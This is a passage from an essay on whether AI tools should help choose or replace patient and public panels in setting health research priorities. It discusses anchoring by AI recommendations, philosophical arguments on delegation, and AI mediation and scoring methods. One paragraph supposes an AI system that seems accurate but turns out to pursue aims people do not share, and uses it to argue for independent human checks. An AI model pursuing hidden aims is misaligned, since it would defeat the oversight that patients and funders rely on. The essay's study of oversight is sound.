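Bao and colleagues also found that scientists rarely propose that something makes no difference, and that every language model in their survey did so even less often. This gap matters more to patients, because people with cystic fibrosis wanted to know whether they could give up part of their treatment without getting worse, which is close to asking whether that part makes a difference. If AI systems seldom propose such questions, a panel that relies on their proposals may have few trials of lighter treatment to choose from.

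### How recommendations influence reviewers

Some systems show reviewers every candidate and add a recommendation. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied this in a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs innovation competitions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 non-expert community screeners evaluated 48 entries to a 2024 competition on fairness in global health. Some screeners worked without AI, while others saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject an entry, with or without a written explanation.

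Across 3,002 decisions, screeners who saw AI recommendations were 19% more likely to decide the way the AI recommended. They followed the AI especially often when it recommended rejection. An explanation had more influence when it was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) report, in an earlier version of the study with the same title, that explanations swayed subjective assessments at every level of expertise. Judgments about which research matters most are largely subjective, so a panel of patients and clinicians could well be as easily swayed.

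Both groups with AI recommendations did better than the screeners who worked alone. But iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the recommendations also led evaluators to go against an expert panel's decisions and pass up promising innovations. Advice can improve decisions on average even when a convincing explanation makes its mistakes harder to notice.

The experiment doesn't establish how much of the effect was anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first opinion or number they hear. Screeners may have followed the advice because it was good. A cleaner test would give some of them random recommendations, which could not improve their decisions. The order in which people see advice may also matter. The Innovation Growth Lab's *Zooming in or panning out* describes a pilot that compares showing AI advice on novelty and feasibility all at once with showing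 it in stages.

The influence on rejections is more worrying for priority setting, because an entry that reviewers wrongly reject usually isn't reviewed again, while one they wrongly pass can still be removed in the next round.

People may treat a place on a shortlist as a recommendation. Participants in the Australian cancer workshop may have found it hard to call any question a low priority partly because all 19 had already passed several rounds of selection. If so, people would tend to give generous ratings to whatever an AI filter shortlisted.

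### What patients would have picked

The researchers who ran these studies did not ask patients or members of the public which research questions they consider important. Almost all the people who rated ideas were researchers. The community screeners in the MIT Solve experiment came closest to a lay panel, but they judged entries to a competition whose theme others had chosen. Bao and colleagues perhaps came closest to measuring importance when they asked scientists about adopting an idea, but those scientists had already decided that the puzzle was worth a paper.

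For the next round of tests, Rajwal and colleagues plan to compare AI rankings with human rankings of unpublished hypotheses, which would keep models from recognising published work. But experts will again do the ranking, so these tests may have the same gap.

A more relevant test would be to give a model the 49 questions from the Australian vote, ask it to choose 19 and count how many of those reached the workshop. A random choice would match about seven on average. The model might have had access to the published results, so a fair test would need a partnership whose results were still private. It would also need to compare the model's choices with the priorities people held after the workshop, not before it.

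Such a test would also have to specify whose choices the model should match. In the Australian vote, the top-seven lists of patients, caregivers and professionals contained 16 different questions in total. A filter that reproduced the professionals' list would have left out nine questions that were on the patients' or caregivers' lists. Training a model on all the votes might not solve this, because its choices would mostly reflect those of caregivers, the largest group.

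## Would it matter if the AI's choice were as good as the public's?

AI shortlists currently match people's choices poorly, which is reason enough not to rely on them. But suppose a model could predict the ten questions that the Australian cancer workshop would choose, accounting for how participants would change their minds during the day. The partnership could then have its Top 10 overnight, and it is not obvious what anyone would lose if the workshop never met.

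### The case for letting AI choose

Kitcher holds that the right research agenda is the one ideal deliberators would choose, and he asks only that real institutions arrive at it, by whatever route. Larroulet Philippi calls such an ideal an "ideal-answer", as opposed to an "ideal-procedure". His example of an ideal-answer is John Rawls's principles of justice. Rawls derived them by imagining people who choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it, but once we have the principles, nobody needs to repeat the exercise. In a democracy, by contrast, the answer to who should govern depends on actually holding an election. If a research agenda is like Rawls's principles, an AI system that finds the right one has done everything Kitcher asks for.

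Real panels probably won't find the public's choice. Few children or adolescents voted in the Australian partnership, many participants in the Dutch climate dialogue were self-selected, and neither exercise could include people not yet born. A model could at least learn from thousands of patients who would never come to a workshop.

An AI system could also consider every candidate. In the normal model used earlier for filters, suppose a panel's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with those of ideal deliberators, while an AI system's scores have a correlation of only 0.5. If the panel discusses 30 candidates taken at random, its ten favourites will be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on average. If the AI system picks ten from 10,000, its choices will average 1.68 standard deviations above the mean. The AI system does better, despite being less accurate, because it has far more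 candidates to choose from, and it would still do better with any correlation above about 0.25.

On these numbers, though, the AI system and the panel do better together than either does alone. If the AI system cut 10,000 candidates to 30 and the panel then chose ten, the average would be about 2.2, provided their errors were unrelated. The case for dropping the panel altogether therefore depends on the AI system being so accurate that people have nothing to add.

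Delay is a more serious objection to panels. Suppose a funder spends nothing for 15 months while a panel deliberates, and then follows the panel's list for five years. With a list from AI, it could have funded research for all six and a quarter years, so the panel's list would have to produce 25% more benefit per year to make up for the wait. If the research would eventually save 1,000 lives a year, finishing it 15 months later would mean 1,250 more deaths.

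Few funders wait like this, because they usually keep funding other work while a partnership runs. A funder in a hurry could also start on an AI system's list and revise it after the workshop. The delay causes deaths only when good research goes undone because nobody has ranked it yet.

Heidari and Mohseni take the harm delay can do seriously, but their answer mostly concerns understanding. They would let doctors use a treatment that works before anyone knows why it works, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century and still do with lithium. This saves time after a discovery but not while people are deciding what to look for. In emergencies, they would also let researchers skip the work of understanding, though people would still choose the questions. They set four conditions for this: the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives agree to it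 democratically, the researchers disclose it, and explaining the results gets priority afterwards.

Leaving the choice to AI may matter little in an epidemic, when people quickly agree that they want a vaccine and can let AI search for one. It matters more when patients disagree, as they do about whether to prioritize longer life or lighter treatment. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that human direction can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests, but they think it is worth keeping despite these problems.

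Defenders of delegation can also point out that the public now has very little say in what gets researched. Irzık and Kurtulmus recall Kitcher's complaint that scientists and a privileged group of "paymasters" set priorities. An AI system that moved some research money to the neglected diseases of the poor could do more good than many excellent workshops on the diseases of rich countries.

### Why a forecast does not replace an election

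Heidari and Mohseni grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI system might understand human values perfectly. They welcome systems that aggregate the public's preferences and propose research agendas, but argue that such a proposal cannot replace the public's decision. Even if an AI system could predict an election with certainty, its prediction would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and vote.

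This reply combines a claim about how people come to have values with a claim about authority. The first is Heidari and Mohseni's claim that people form their values by deliberating, rather than discovering values that were already fixed. That alone doesn't rule out prediction, since a good enough model could predict how people will change their minds. It is a bigger problem for prediction if the same discussion could end in several ways. At the Australian workshop, for example, the facilitators had to average the rankings of three separate groups. If the outcome depends on who joins which group or who speaks first, even a perfect model could only give several possible agendas and their probabilities, and someone would still have to choose between them.

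The claim about authority holds even if only one outcome is possible. People who lose an election have reason to accept the result because they could vote and try to persuade others, and an accurate forecast gives them neither chance. But nearly every adult can vote in an election, whereas 474 people voted in the Australian partnership and 27 attended its workshop. Most families affected by childhood cancer already had the Top 10 chosen for them by other people. The comparison with elections therefore supports open surveys and votes more than small workshops.

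For some patients, a prediction of their views may be the best anyone can get. The organisers of the pressure ulcer partnership struggled to reach people who were too frail to leave home. A good estimate of what those people would say seems better than leaving them out, and Heidari and Mohseni could accept it as information for the people who decide.

Heidari and Mohseni cite Kitcher for the idea that deliberation settles which questions are significant. But Kitcher supports them less than they suggest, because he doesn't require the deliberation to take place. Larroulet Philippi finds passages in Kitcher's 2011 book that treat the procedure itself as the ideal, but they concern simpler matters, such as rules for experiments on animals. Heidari and Mohseni therefore need their own reason why people must actually deliberate. They appeal to collective self-determination, arguing that a society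 governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue.

### Real and imagined democracy

Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, criticises Kitcher's ideal, but his main argument supports Heidari and Mohseni. He asks whether the usual reasons for democracy also support following the result of an imagined vote. John Stuart Mill, for example, thought that taking part in public decisions improved people's character, and a discussion that never happens can't do that. People also aren't governing themselves when someone else works out what they would have decided.

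Another common reason for letting the public choose is that groups can be good at finding the right answer. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of them is more reliable than any single voter. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Keren says we can easily imagine a vote that meets these conditions perfectly, but we are not very good at predicting what it would choose.

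An accurate AI system would remove this last difficulty but not the other two. It would also make more pressing Keren's point that if following imagined votes worked as well as holding real ones, that would be a powerful argument against real democracy in government too. Anyone who would let AI set the research agenda because it can predict the public's choice has to explain why it shouldn't also replace parliament. One answer is that medical charities, unlike parliaments, can't coerce everyone. That is a fair answer for a charity, but a weaker one for a national funder that spends taxes.

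Keren then rejects Kitcher's ideal altogether, because valuing democracy doesn't require setting every goal democratically. People with a right to their own money may spend it on the research they like. If a question matters only because people want to know the answer, the scientists who devote their lives to such questions have more at stake than everyone else, so a utilitarian might give them more say. Citizens with equal political power might also vote to fund research by a fixed principle, such as reducing the most suffering, instead of deliberating about the agenda each time.

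If Keren is right, the ideal deliberators' choice is not what makes an agenda right, so an AI system that matched their choice would not necessarily have found the right agenda. But his argument also challenges Heidari and Mohseni, who cannot simply assume that the public is entitled to set the agenda. Their case is strongest for research that the public pays for or that patients have to live with, but even there, citizens could vote to let an AI system choose. Heidari and Mohseni would probably reply that people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand, so the vote preserves self-determination only if citizens can still follow what the system does and take back the power to choose.

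Keren still leaves Kitcher's imagined discussion a modest use as a warning. If the actual agenda differs from what ideal deliberators would approve, someone's interests may have gone unnoticed. A predictive model could help find such differences. If it estimated that patients would rank lighter treatment far above its current place on a funder's list, the funder would have good reason to ask them.

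### Nobody could check the match

An AI system might make the same choices as Kitcher's ideal deliberators without anyone being able to tell. Larroulet Philippi argues that those choices are unknowable, and he uses Rawls to show how hard they are to predict. Rawls made prediction as easy as he could. His imagined people do not know their own circumstances, all want the same basic goods, and choose from a short list of principles. Philosophers still dispute whether he predicted their choice correctly. Kitcher's deliberators, by contrast, bring every point of view in the world and must decide how much support every possible research project should receive.

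Kitcher does claim to know one of their answers, the fair-share principle for medical research. Larroulet Philippi replies that nothing in the ideal settles even this. The deliberators might give priority to the people who are worst off instead of counting total suffering. They might also disagree about diseases that are harder to treat. Suppose two diseases cause equal suffering, but progress against one costs three times as much as progress against the other. Informed and considerate people could defend favouring the cheaper one to get the most progress for the money, splitting the money in half to give both equal effort, or spending three-quarters of it on the harder one to get equal expected results.

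Larroulet Philippi argues that a real citizen panel also could not provide the correct answers for judging the AI's choice. Its members would have to understand a wide range of research and devote themselves to promoting one another's wishes, and no organiser can guarantee that.

Defenders of delegation could claim that a model matches ideal deliberators, but nobody can test that. The claim that it matches real panels is testable, but a model that did so would reproduce the choices of the unrepresentative panels it was supposed to improve on. Testing this second claim would also require many panels. Even if a model matched all ten partnerships in a test, the results would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Ten partnerships at 15 months each would take more than 12 years in total, although different organisers could run them at the same time.

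Larroulet Philippi's objection does not favour real panels over AI, because panels cannot show that they match the ideal either. It does suggest a more modest way to compare the two. He cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that we can recognise less discrimination as an improvement without knowing what a perfectly just society would look like. Someone could similarly defend an AI-made agenda on the grounds that it gives more money to badly neglected diseases, without claiming that ideal deliberators would have chosen it.

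People would still have to agree on what counts as an improvement. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes experiments in which AI research agents do similar scientific work under different rules. These experiments can show whether the agents keep to the objectives people gave them, but not whether those objectives are legitimate.

### Reasons to trust the result

Patients also need some reason to believe that an agenda reflects their values. Irzık and Kurtulmus make a similar point about scientific findings. They distinguish basic trust, which requires honest scientists and reliable research, from "enhanced" trust, which also requires that scientists weigh the risks of error as the public would and that the public has good reason to believe they do. Irzık and Kurtulmus compare three financial advisers who recommend the same investment to a cautious client. The first knows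 nothing about finance, so the advice is worthless. The second is competent but enjoys risk, so the client should invest only some of her money. Only the third, who is competent and as cautious as she is, gives her reason to invest all of it.

Their conditions concern how much evidence scientists should demand, not which questions they should study, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. A patient has more reason to accept a research agenda if she knows that whoever set it weighs extra years of life against daily treatment roughly as she does.

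A real panel can help give the public a reason to trust its conclusion. Kitcher suggested that citizens who have learned about an issue could report back to everyone else. Irzık and Kurtulmus add that other people can then assume they would have reached the same view if they had gone through the same process. Nobody can vouch for a predicted discussion in this way. People could trust a model for other reasons, such as a long public record of correct predictions, but compiling that record would require real panels.

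It also matters who runs the model. Irzık and Kurtulmus count conflicts of interest as a reason to withhold trust, and a company that sells AI for research has an interest in which questions people pursue. Partnerships exclude drug companies from voting for much the same reason.

Some communities may want people like themselves to be involved even if a model is accurate. In the Tuskegee study, from 1932 to 1972, American researchers left syphilis untreated in African American men and lied to them about their condition. Irzık and Kurtulmus cite more recent research which found that African American patients were more likely to follow medical advice from African American doctors, especially if they distrusted the medical system. Although that research concerned advice rather than research priorities, people with this history have good reason to want more than an assurance that software has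 predicted their wishes.

### Who answers for the choice

DeBardeleben raises a different objection, which applies however well an AI system chooses. Institutions have a reason to use their authority properly because misusing it can affect their own future. Present AI agents have no such stake. Engineers may be able to make an agent behave well, but its future still won't depend on how it behaves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives practical examples: nobody can dismiss an AI system from a job, take away its professional licence or make it pay compensation.

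This does not rule out letting an AI system choose. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI does not fundamentally change accountability in science, as long as records show which person or system did what, and why. The law already holds institutions liable for negligence by their staff. A research funder could likewise be held responsible for a list its software produced, and its board members could lose their seats over it.

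Punishing someone is only part of accountability, however. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines it as having to answer to a forum that can ask for information, discuss it and impose sanctions. A funder that relies on predictions would find the discussion difficult. If parents asked why a question about school had missed the Top 10, the board could say only that the model had predicted this result. People who had attended a workshop could explain what persuaded them, and the parents could argue back. A board that approves a list it cannot explain comes close to what *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls an illusion of accountability.

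This objection would hold even if the AI were perfectly accurate, but it might not hold forever. Heidari and Mohseni point out that communities decide who can be held responsible and have changed their minds about this before. They think that if AI systems could one day answer for their claims as scientists do, the wider community would have to decide how to share the work of directing research with them.

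### Which objections would better AI remove?

Some common objections depend on faults that developers may fix. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that current systems favour problems that are easy to measure and rich in data, so harder problems with little data go unstudied. For example, a system set to improve how well a battery material conducts ions inherits the decision to put conductivity ahead of whether the material can be manufactured or recycled. A better system might correct for this. Heidari and Mohseni treat the evidence that AI narrows the range of topics as a reason for caution now, but do not rest their case on it.

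Heidari and Mohseni's argument for an independent check would last longer. A system that has been accurate so far may fail in a new area or turn out to pursue aims that people do not share, and people cannot rule out either by relying only on the system. Suppose a model had correctly predicted the priorities of people with cystic fibrosis for years. When modulator drugs changed the treatment, the only sure way to find out whether the model still worked would have been to ask patients again. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this argument would matter less if AI systems reliably pursued human aims and people could verify that they did, but they say self-determination would matter as much as before.

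In *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2023), Botvinick and Gershman also argue that AI should remain a tool however intelligent it becomes, with limits that are moral, social and legal instead of technological. They distinguish an AI scientist that finds a better way to fold proteins from one that says it would rather study something else. But they reserve the key decisions for human scientists, so their limits would give patients no more say than they have today.

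The argument from self-determination is also weaker where the public has no say to lose, as when software replaces a foundation's staff. Heidari and Mohseni reply that the shortage of public involvement is a reason to make deliberation more inclusive, not to replace it. That is persuasive if someone will pay for the deliberation. If the realistic alternatives are the foundation's staff and a model that has learned from thousands of patients, patients would control neither, but the model might well serve them better.

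Heidari and Mohseni say that communities should reserve full deliberation for important decisions, as legislatures do, and can delegate many routine choices. In Google's leukaemia project, once people had decided to look for drugs that attack the cancer, choosing which five of the 30 candidates to test was mostly technical, and an accurate system could have done it. Excluding the bone drug pamidronate from the wider search was less routine, because it also settled which benefits to patients counted.

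## Can AI tools help public deliberation handle more questions?

A patient partnership's workshop can discuss about 25 questions in a day. AI tools could raise that number by doing the work around the discussion, which would leave people more time to exchange reasons. The tools could also settle questions that people would otherwise have discussed. A panel would then get through a longer list, but its capacity to deliberate would not increase.

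### Sorting survey answers

By the James Lind Alliance's estimates, the information specialist's work takes 20 to 30 of the roughly 250 to 375 working days in a partnership. Software that did all of this work would therefore shorten the partnership by about 5 to 12%. It would save more time where the specialist works part-time. At two days a week, 25 days of work take about three months, which is a fifth of a 15-month partnership.

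Recent partnerships have relied on people to sort submissions. For *Updating unanswered questions for stillbirth research*, which revised an earlier British list, two investigators screened and categorised the submissions, and pairs of steering group members wrote the questions. They then traced all the questions back to the original submissions to make sure nothing important was missing, and ended up with 89 questions. For *Research priorities for oral health in people with severe mental ill-health*, researchers worked in two pairs, sorted the submissions independently and settled differences by discussion.

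Researchers have used language models for similar work outside these partnerships. *Nonpatient Stakeholder Perspectives on the Use of Gamification and Financial Incentives* describes a consensus exercise about apps that encourage people to take their medicine. Three researchers each coded the first six survey responses and agreed on a common approach. One then coded the rest, and the other two reviewed the results. They used generative AI only after this, to help identify themes and draft statements for the participants to consider. In *Patient Experience with Intranasal Esketamine in Treatment-Resistant Depression*, the researchers also read and grouped all the patients' answers before giving them to ChatGPT, then compared its groups with their own and with the original text. In *Priorities and Implementation Barriers in End-to-End Digital Transformation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*,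 a study of drug companies, the researchers started by having ChatGPT group workshop notes, but they treated its groupings as a starting point and coded the material again by hand.

These are careful checks, but they can't have saved much time, because people still read the material themselves. People can do that with 700 submissions. With 10,000, a team would probably have to check a sample. If they read 300 randomly chosen submissions that the software had set aside and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the submissions set aside were wrongly excluded. This would take ten hours at two minutes per submission. The remaining mistakes could still matter if they fell mostly on one group, such as children or people writing in a second language, so the team should sample those groups separately.

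Privacy may also limit which models a partnership can use. Patients' answers often contain medical histories, and the esketamine team removed identifying details before using ChatGPT. Funders have similar worries about grant proposals. For *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), the funder required models that can run offline, and the researchers used only small and medium-sized ones because the largest need expensive equipment. A charity with one part-time coordinator would probably be limited to smaller models too.

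Sorting software might make a workshop's discussion better informed, but it does not by itself let the workshop discuss more questions. In *Research priorities for faecal incontinence in adults*, a partnership turned 991 submissions into 54 summary questions, about 18 submissions for each. If software recorded which submissions led to each question, participants could read some of them when they disagreed about what the question meant.

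### How much participants need to know

Some workshop time goes to explaining the questions. AI could reduce this time by drafting briefings and answering participants' questions. Suppose a group spends ten minutes on each question, including three on explanation, and a good briefing makes that explanation unnecessary. A workshop with 240 minutes of discussion could then cover 34 questions instead of 24, and people would have just as long to argue about each.

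It is less clear how much a briefing has to cover. In 2014, NASA consulted citizens about its plans for asteroids and Mars through ECAST, a network that runs public forums on science and technology. Several hundred people applied for 183 places at forums in Arizona and Boston, and ECAST chose participants to reflect each state's population. They received background material in advance, watched a video covering the same material, and talked in facilitated groups of six to eight. They could also send questions to NASA's experts.

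In the last hour, participants compared three ways to explore Mars: keeping the crew in orbit while robots worked on the ground, landing people for a short visit, or building a permanent settlement. The briefing covered the technical challenges and the trade-offs in cost and schedule, but it contained no real history of how Mars had become a goal of space policy. One participant suspected that the planners had worked out a price so high that they were ashamed to reveal it. ECAST prepared the briefing from information NASA supplied, and the people who write a briefing can influence the result of the deliberation.

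Kitcher's idea of tutoring suggests a standard for such forums. Participants should learn how a question came to seem important and which of their own values it affects. They are ready once they feel able to give a view, without passing a technical test. This sensibly keeps experts from deciding who is qualified to speak, but feeling ready is weak evidence of understanding, because a fluent AI briefing could make people confident even if it was inaccurate. Organisers could also ask each participant what would change if researchers answered the question, and for whom. Someone who can explain that a trial might let patients stop using an inhaled drug knows enough to discuss its priority, even if she could not design the trial.

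Briefings also take time to read. At 200 words each, briefings on 49 questions would take about 40 minutes, but briefings on 1,000 would take 14 hours. AI can write all 1,000 overnight, but most participants would have to rely on someone else to choose which ones to read.

### Voting on thousands of questions

Even 54 questions may be too many for some people. In the faecal incontinence partnership's interim vote, 584 people responded but only 373 chose any of the questions. The other 211 may have stopped for reasons other than the length of the list.

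A wiki survey shows each person two ideas at a time instead of a long list. The person picks one and sees another pair, and can stop at any point or add an idea for others to vote on. The software then estimates how often each idea would beat another chosen at random. Matthew Salganik and Karen Levy describe the method in *Wiki Surveys* (2015). When New York City used it to collect ideas for its sustainability plan, about 1,400 people took part, and eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from residents rather than the city's original list.

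The number of possible pairs grows quickly, but nobody has to compare them all. With *n* ideas and *V* votes, each idea appears on average in

2*V*/*n*

comparisons. If the 1,417 people in the second cystic fibrosis exercise had each voted on 20 pairs, they would have cast 28,340 votes, and each of the 986 questions would have appeared about 57 times. That would put the margin of error on a question's win rate at roughly 13 percentage points either way. This is enough to separate popular questions from unpopular ones, but not to tell the tenth from the thirtieth. With 10,000 questions and the same number of votes, each would appear fewer than six times and the margin would be about 41 points. A wiki survey can therefore handle far more questions than a meeting, but it needs ten times as many votes to rank ten times as many questions equally well.

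On Polis, an online platform, people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on the statements of others. They can't reply to one another, which discourages abuse but also prevents argument. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that have support across the groups. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 statements about the area's future. The average participant therefore voted on about 130 statements, or 3%.

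Google's Jigsaw unit, which used AI to analyse the results, found at least 80% agreement on more than half of the statements. Finding agreement helps a town council looking for policies that few people will oppose, but it is less useful for setting research priorities. The participants in the Australian cancer workshop, who found it hard to call anything a low priority, would presumably have voted "agree" on every question. Asking people to choose between two questions at least forces them to rank one below the other.

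In both systems, people vote without hearing why others disagree, so the votes can't replace a workshop any more than an ordinary survey can.

Wiki surveys could replace an AI filter, however. Thousands of people could each cast a few votes to reduce a long list to the 25 questions that a workshop has time for. The organisers would have to stop the largest group from deciding everything. *Ethics and health research priority setting* points out that partnerships give patients and carers the same weight as clinicians in the interim vote, and a wiki survey would need a similar rule. It would also need to keep out false voters. The Australian workshop attracted fraudulent applicants, and an open website would be even easier to abuse.

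### AI as a mediator

Other systems are designed to preserve some of the exchange between participants. The best-known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which typically works with groups of about five people.

1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the whole group. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system selects the drafts likely to have the widest support.
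3. The members rank the leading drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system revises the statement in response, and the members choose again.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in the UK on political questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest preference, and groups were less divided afterwards. But software could work with hundreds of groups at once, whereas a human mediator can work with only a few.

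The members of a group influence one another only through the statements. They read a summary that takes account of other people's views, and their criticisms affect the next version. Unlike a vote, this process lets people learn that others disagree and respond. But they do not talk to each other as they would in a workshop, where a patient worn out by her treatment can describe her mornings and answer questions about them.

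A statement that everyone accepts may also leave the choice between priorities unresolved. Patients might all agree that research should make treatment lighter without shortening lives, but a funder with money for one trial would still not know whether to test stopping a drug or look for one that extends life. The Dutch research agenda had the same weakness. A mediator for research priorities would have to ask people to rank specific questions and then help them explain their rankings to one another.

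Running many groups at once would not remove this difficulty. For example, 200 groups could each discuss five questions and cover 1,000 between them, but each group would know nothing about the other 995. People would then have to compare the groups' favourites at a later meeting. AI mediation could make such small groups affordable and so increase deliberative capacity, but it would not let any one group discuss the whole list.

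### When AI proposes the priorities

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method already works without group discussion. Experts submit research ideas, and a management team merges them and sets the criteria, often five. Each expert then scores every idea alone, giving 1 if it is likely to meet a criterion, 0 if unlikely, and 0.5 if the expert is unsure. An idea's score on each criterion is the average over the experts who answered, and its overall score is the average over the criteria. Working separately keeps a forceful colleague from swaying everyone, but experts also don't hear each other's good arguments. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* reports more than 200 published exercises that use the method or a version of it.

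Scoring research ideas is tedious, which helps explain why the organisers of these exercises are interested in AI. In a World Health Organization exercise on traditional, complementary and integrative medicine, each expert had to score 157 ideas on five criteria, a total of 785 judgments. Of the 120 people invited, 34 did so. Scoring 10,000 ideas on five criteria, with 40 scorers per idea and 785 judgments per scorer, would take about 2,550 experts. The largest national exercise described in the CHNRI review, in India, had 893.

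So far, their comparisons have not tested whether AI can do the scoring. In *WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine*, Ahn, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked three language models, in a single sentence, for the field's top ten research priorities. The models did not receive the 157 ideas or the five criteria. Their first three answers look very different from the experts'.

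| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Traditional medicine for blood sugar and diabetes | Interactions between herbs and drugs in older patients | Traditional exercise to prevent frailty in old age |
| ChatGPT-4o | Evidence of safety and efficacy | Integration into primary health care | Regulation, quality and standardisation |
| Claude 3.5 | Efficacy and safety | How treatments work | Global health integration |
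| Grok 3 | Standardised research methods | Research capacity and training | More funding for research |

Ahn and colleagues found several themes shared by ChatGPT's list and the experts' list, and they regard this as additional validation of the experts' list. That seems too generous. They count ChatGPT's "Addressing NCDs" (non-communicable diseases) as a match for the diabetes question, but that heading also covers heart disease, cancer and much else. Almost any list of health research would contain such a match. Their conclusion that the experts' priorities were more specific and easier to act on is better supported.

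An earlier comparison shows that broad headings can hide differences in priorities. Song, Adeloye and colleagues (2024), in *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, had 42 experts score 163 ideas and asked ChatGPT 3.5 for its own list. ChatGPT put developing vaccines and speeding up their approval first. The experts put increasing the production of vaccines and medicines in low- and middle-income countries first. Song and colleagues treat these as corresponding priorities, but a new vaccine made entirely in rich countries would satisfy only ChatGPT's priority. Nine of the experts' top 20 ideas named low- and middle-income countries, while none of ChatGPT's 14 priorities did. This partly reflects whom the organisers asked, since the experts belonged to a global health society with members in many such countries. Even so, the lists differ on whose needs matter, and grouping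 both under "vaccines" would hide that difference.

The models in both comparisons are now old, and current ones given all the ideas and criteria would probably do better. Earlier work on journal articles gives some reason for optimism. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* notes that models scored articles inaccurately overall but could still rank them in a similar order to people, which is what matters to a funder choosing ten projects. But the AI judges in the large survey of scientists agreed only weakly with them about which hypotheses were feasible, and feasibility is one of the usual CHNRI criteria.

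A fair test also has to allow for disagreement among the experts. In the traditional medicine exercise, 17 experts came from high-income countries and 17 from poorer ones, and the two groups' top tens had only four ideas in common. The experts from poorer countries gave second place to the contribution of traditional health practitioners to fighting diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis, but that idea was in neither the other group's top ten nor the combined one. Some of the difference is probably chance, because each group was so small. Even so, a model trained to predict the combined ranking would learn to leave that idea out, and a model that closely matched one group's ranking would match the other's poorly.

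In *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises*, Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2025) encouraged research on how far AI can replicate a conventional exercise. In an opinion piece the same year, *Can AI tools identify crucial health-related research questions?*, they wrote that the answer was not yet clear. *Ideometrics* proposes testing the hypothesis that people and language models together will be more consistent or robust than people alone. Consistency would be a limited achievement, though, because a model can consistently undervalue a disease such as malaria.

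It might be better to judge priorities by their results, but few people have tried. The CHNRI review describes one attempt, which followed 20 newborn health priorities from 2014 to 2022. Researchers had taken up eight to a high degree, 11 moderately and one very little. This result is encouraging for the method, but it can't show whether the research would have happened anyway or whether other questions would have done more good.

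A model that scored ideas in place of the experts would replace their judgment but not a discussion, since the CHNRI method doesn't include one at that stage. The method also lets non-experts decide how much each criterion should count. In an exercise on the long-term effects of COVID-19 on people with airways disease, 48 experts scored 98 topics and patients weighted some of the criteria.

The weight given to each criterion could affect the ranking a good deal. In the traditional medicine exercise, all five criteria counted equally, and the question about herbs and drugs finished just ahead of the one about exercise and frailty. The herb question ranked first for feasibility but only 15th for its effect on equity, while the exercise question ranked second for equity but outside the top ten for feasibility. If patients had cared much more about equity, the order could well have been reversed.

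A panel could therefore discuss the weights once and have a model use them to score thousands of ideas, far more than the panel could read. But the panel would also have to agree on which groups count as underserved, or it would leave that decision to the model that scores ideas for equity.

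## What rules and institutions could keep research priorities under human control?

If a panel decides how much each criterion counts and a model scores the proposals, the panel controls its agenda only through the rules it gives the model. Funders can also limit how many proposals each person submits, check the proposals a filter rejected, or reserve places for ones it ranked low.

In principle, a funder can use a filter without effectively delegating its decisions to it if someone with authority endorses the filter's criteria, if an equally defensible filter would give the same outcome, or if people can contest an exclusion.

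### Criteria and budget shares

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed criteria for funding whole fields of science in a 1963 essay, *Criteria for Scientific Choice*. His internal criteria are whether a field is ready for progress and whether its researchers are competent, which specialists can judge. His external criteria are what the work would contribute to technology, society and neighbouring sciences. Weinberg gave the external criteria more weight, because a field can be ready and have competent researchers but still have a weaker claim to funding than another field. DeBardeleben argues that automated ranking does not remove this problem, because every ranking rule contains judgments about these kinds of value.

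Suppose a cystic fibrosis panel adopts the three external criteria, and a model scores every candidate question from 0 to 10 on each. Two of the questions might score as follows.

| | Scientific merit | Technological merit | Social merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do modulators help some patients less than others? | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Can patients on modulators stop an inhaled drug? | 3 | 3 | 9 |

With equal weights, the question about modulators wins by 6.3 to 5.0. If the panel gives social merit 60% of the weight and the other two criteria 20% each, the question about stopping a drug wins by 6.6 to 5.4. The panel sets priorities by choosing the weights, and the model can apply them to 10,000 questions as easily as to two.

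The result still depends on what "social merit" means. The 9 for stopping a drug is based on the assumption that patients' free time matters a great deal. If social merit meant extra years of life, a model might give that question a 3 and the question about modulators a 7. The question about modulators would then score higher, 7.2 to 3.0, with the same panel weights.

When reinterpreting a criterion changes a score by *d* points, the total changes by *w* × *d*, where *w* is the criterion's weight. Here the drop from 9 to 3 lowers the question's total by 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points. A panel that puts more weight on a vague criterion therefore leaves more of the decision to the model.

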